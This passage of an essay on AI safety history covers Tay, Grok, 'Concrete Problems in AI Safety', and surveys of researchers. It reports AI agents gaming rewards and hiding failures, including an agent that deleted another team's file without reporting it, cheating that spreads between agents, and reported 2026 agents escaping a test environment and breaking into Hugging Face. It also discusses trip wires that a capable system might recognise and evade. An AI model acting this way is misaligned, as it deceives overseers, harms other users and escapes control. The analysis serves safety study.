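Censorship can't be the whole explanation, because BuzzFeed News reported that a similar bot in Japan had also avoided trouble. The contrast doesn't excuse Microsoft either. If XiaoIce was safe because of where it ran, its record was no reason to expect Tay to be safe on Twitter.

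### Was Tay evidence about long-term risk?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had written about how AI might become dangerous, told TechRepublic that Tay's behaviour "was to be expected". He said that a system that learns from its users will reflect their behaviour, so its makers have to teach it explicitly what is inappropriate. His argument applies to learning systems in general, including much more powerful ones.

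Matt Scherer, who was writing about the regulation of AI, noted in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), on the Future of Life Institute's website, that most headlines blamed the trolls. He thought this hardly mattered for a bot that sent juvenile tweets, but asked whether people would still blame the "teachers" when an educational program or an autonomous weapon learned to do harm. It might be impossible to trace bad behaviour to its source if the system had picked it up in thousands of small pieces from different people, some of whom didn't know it was learning from them. Limiting what a system can learn would not be an easy solution, because that might also stop it from learning useful things. Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

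*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2017, also treated Tay as a general warning. It attributed the problem to the nature of software that deals directly with the public and changes itself in response to its interactions. Both this argument and Scherer's are about a maker who can't predict what a system will become after release, and neither requires superintelligence or an AI that resists control. Tay is a weaker example for both arguments if Merity was right that it never learned from its users.

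People who argued against treating Tay as evidence about AI risk said it was too stupid. Louis Rosenberg, who ran the company Unanimous AI, told TechRepublic that it was like a parrot picking up bad words in a seedy bar. Commenters in *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, a thread on LessWrong, mostly agreed, although many of them took long-term risk seriously. One wrote that a wolverine with a Chinese flag painted on it will bite if you poke it, but that doesn't make bites the main danger of provoking the Chinese army. Another pointed out that Tay had no goals concerning the world, so it wasn't even a weak example of an AI with bad goals.

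This seems right about Tay itself. Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo was about a program that pursued a known objective so well that experts misread its moves. Tay's tweets were easy to understand and could be explained without a theory of powerful optimisers.

A third commenter on LessWrong had a better reason to care about Tay. This person argued that although chatbots don't resemble superintelligence, the researchers, managers and funders behind them resemble the people likely to build advanced AI. Tay was therefore evidence about whether a large, competent company would anticipate an obvious problem. Other commenters thought Microsoft could have asked its own staff to attack the bot before release. Someone replied to the argument about developers that they would hopefully put more effort into the safety of advanced AI than that of a Twitter bot.

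That hope is reasonable, because the worst outcome for Microsoft was embarrassment, and companies usually take more care when more is at stake. Even so, this is the strongest link between Tay and long-term risk, and it holds whether or not Tay learned anything from Twitter. It also fits what Quinn and Sinders wrote. They blamed poor design for unintended harm, and three months later "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident in the same way.

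Yampolskiy predicted that the problem "will continue to happen". In July 2025 it happened on the same platform, by then renamed X and owned by Elon Musk. Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which resembles Microsoft's first account of Tay. But *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had just instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company later blamed an update that had brought back old instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay's first run on Twitter. Grok was far more capable than Tay, so its posts could not be excused on the grounds that the program was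 too simple to recognize offensive content.

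## Did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" persuade machine learning researchers that long-term risk deserved attention?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared on 21 June 2016, three months after Microsoft withdrew Tay. Its six authors worked in machine learning, unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had written about AI risk from outside the field. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, one of Google's machine learning groups. John Schulman was at the research company OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

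In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated risk as a matter of accidents, in which a system built for a task does something harmful that its designers didn't expect. They deliberately left out superintelligence. They thought "extreme scenarios" led to vague speculation and weren't needed to discuss accidents. But they expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems learned by trial and error, worked in messier surroundings and acted without a person checking each step.

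### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems and sorted them by what had gone wrong in the design. Its running example was a robot that cleans an office.

| Cause | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective function is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
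| The objective function is right but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| The objective function is right but the robot's learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| | Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

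Some of these are harder to fix than they look. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Subtracting points for any change to the room would make the robot resist changes that people make. A better version subtracts points only for differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing. This can still fail, because doing nothing may be unsafe when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

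Distributional shift had already caused a notorious accident. On Conn's podcast in August 2016, Amodei described how Google photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, partly because the people in its training data were mostly white. He thought the software should have detected that its input was unfamiliar and been more cautious. Crawford was writing about this sort of present-day harm, so the paper's categories covered some of her concerns as well as Bostrom's.

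### Why closing its eyes is a good move for the robot

Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for not seeing messes might close its eyes. They give no numbers, but suppose a room has five messes and the robot loses a point for each one it sees at the end of the day. It scores −5 if it does nothing and 0 if it cleans up all five. It also scores 0 if it closes its eyes and leaves the room dirty.

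With a small change, cheating becomes the better strategy. Suppose the robot loses a point per visible mess at the end of every minute, and needs a minute to clean up each one. A robot that cleans with its eyes open loses 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points before the room is clean, while one that closes its eyes at the start loses none. Trial-and-error training favours whatever scores best, so it would push the robot towards closing its eyes.

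The obvious fixes create new loopholes. If the robot earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because cleaning normally takes a lot of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Limiting the total reward doesn't help either, because a robot with its eyes closed already has the top score of 0. Combining several measures of cleanliness should make cheating harder, unless the same trick fools all of them.

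Amodei and colleagues also suggested "trip wires", loopholes that designers would deliberately leave in a system and monitor, stopping the system if it exploited one. They warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

There were already real examples of these problems in 2016. Programs had learned to win video games by exploiting glitches. In an older experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

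The paper's list of causes also includes a more serious case, in which a person supplies the reward and the system has an incentive to "coerce or harm" them to get it. Amodei and colleagues added that a system that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it. These passages describe a long-term risk without calling it one, but they take up only a few sentences in a paper whose examples are mostly about a cleaning robot.

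### How the authors presented it, and who liked it

On 22 June, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that he wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. He called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", so a sceptic could accept the research without believing that disaster was imminent.

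OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had "wondered just how much safety research can be done today". Ng had raised the same objection when he compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* answered it by proposing experiments that researchers could start immediately. In one, a program has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them, and the vases are in different places each time. In another, a program learns an Atari game while receiving its reward only a few times.

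People who worried about long-term risk were pleased. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a "milestone" and thought the problems it described mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. MIRI's newsletter called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" and noted coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. On LessWrong, a commenter in *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* liked that the robot's failures were not like *Terminator*, since that might make some people discuss them more seriously. The thread then turned to whether anyone could keep a superintelligence confined to a computer.

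Amodei said on Conn's podcast that AI researchers had been "extremely positive" as well. His best example was Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and a vocal critic of worries about long-term risk, who told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper had given them something they could write papers about.

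An author is not the best judge of his own paper's reception, and people who dislike a paper often ignore it. Etzioni's praise is still significant because he had no reason to flatter the other side. But he was praising research on accidents, and three months later he published an article arguing that superintelligence was not a threat. All these reactions come from blogs, a newsletter, a forum and a podcast, so they don't show how people on Twitter received the paper.

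### Did the short term and the long term need different research?

Conn had invited Amodei and Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, to discuss that summer's White House symposia, where she had heard speakers insist on talking only about short-term issues. The White House had shown some interest in the wider question. According to MIRI's newsletter, it had asked the public to comment by 22 July on subjects including "safety and control issues for AI".

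Amodei thought the two sets of problems were closely related. He said negative side effects or reward hacking in a system more powerful than people would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described. He was glad somebody was thinking about those scenarios and called his disagreement with that community "tactical". He preferred problems he could test on an existing system, because he could try a solution, see which part of the problem remained and try again.

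This is a good argument for starting with cleaning robots, but a weaker one for expecting the solutions to carry over. Testing a method on a robot that cannot coerce its owner does not directly show whether the method would stop a robot that can, and Amodei and colleagues had admitted that a capable system might recognize a trip wire as a trap. Amodei said only that he hoped the early work would help researchers understand the later problems.

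Baum, who had attended one of the symposia, thought the two camps were closer than they seemed. In his experience, many AI researchers cared about the social effects of their work but found superintelligence remote, speculative and a little odd. They could help by doing safety research that was useful now and might also be useful later, without having to settle the argument about superintelligence.

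He was more worried about indifference than opposition. When he had raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues had more or less told him "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." Amodei had heard similar things from machine learning researchers. He didn't mind if even a large fraction of them felt that way, as long as enough others worked on safety. He said too few were doing so a year earlier, but several people had approached him about it since he moved to OpenAI that summer.

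### Etzioni's poll

On 20 September, Etzioni published a poll in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had written on his behalf in March to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work. Its only question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

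Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) thought it would never arrive. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom also thought that expert surveys put too little weight on late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither Russell nor Bostrom considered superintelligence dangerous.

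They were right that whether to work on the problem now depends on how long the work will take as well as when superintelligence will arrive. If superintelligence is 40 years away and making it safe takes 30 years, researchers need to start within a decade. If making it safe takes five years, they can wait 35. Etzioni's poll asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and the answer "more than 25 years" could mean 26 or 500. It left out how bad the outcome might be and whether research done today would still be useful by then. Dafoe and Russell compared the poll to dismissing climate change because the worst of it is decades away.

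Some of the people Etzioni was criticising had made this argument before. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) was by two writers who expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought that making smarter-than-human AI safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. That estimate is also a guess, but how long the safety work will take is the right thing to estimate. Ng's objection was different from Etzioni's, and this argument doesn't answer it, because if nobody can do useful work yet, starting early achieves nothing.

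Dafoe and Russell's own statistics were not much stronger. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but the experts had said only that they expected it. They also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, but only 29 replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

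Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and stressed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data. He didn't answer the point about timing. He wrote "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

### What machine learning researchers thought

A larger survey that year did cover the danger and whether it was worth working on. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey included an excerpt from an argument by Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. In his reply to Etzioni, Russell described the danger as setting loose an optimisation process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its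 objectives", with unpredictable and perhaps irreversible results.

Seventy per cent thought Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% put it among the most important in the field, and 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought the problem was moderately important or more but less valuable to work on now than others in the field.

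This describes the sceptics better than Etzioni's headline did. Most of them were closer to Ng and LeCun, who thought it was too early to do much about the danger, than to the view that it was imaginary. Only a third rated Russell's problem harder than other problems in the field.

Respondents were more supportive when asked about society's priorities than about their own field's. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% to an "extremely good" one.

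The survey's answers about timing also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked other researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the figure was 122 years. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the 77-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled view. This is another reason not to rely much on Etzioni's categories.

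The survey can't show whether "Concrete Problems" changed anyone's mind, because it ran from 3 May to 28 June and was nearly over when the paper came out. Respondents were also somewhat less senior than non-respondents, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, although Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. The results are most useful for describing the audience that Amodei and colleagues were writing for. Most of that audience already accepted that there was a problem but doubted the value of working on it now, and the paper's list of experiments was aimed at that doubt.

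### Surveys and cheating agents since 2016

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. They published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. He may be right, but respondents to the 2016 survey had divided their probabilities among five outcomes, good and bad, and the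 median for the worst was also 5%. In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum post asking for newer figures, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

Reward hacking is now routinely measured. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but that some haven't done so.

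Gray Swan uses the term more broadly than Amodei and colleagues did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. In the 2016 paper's terms, that is closer to a negative side effect, like the broken vase. Cheating is also hard to detect, because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in programming tasks and automatically recording which agents use them, much like the trip wires in the 2016 paper.

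A low rate of cheating in one agent may not last when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and most agents copied even cheats labelled as rejected.

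Some recent cases are much more serious than a robot closing its eyes. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also reports that in August Anthropic researchers found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. That finding supports Amodei's hope that studying small failures would help explain larger ones.
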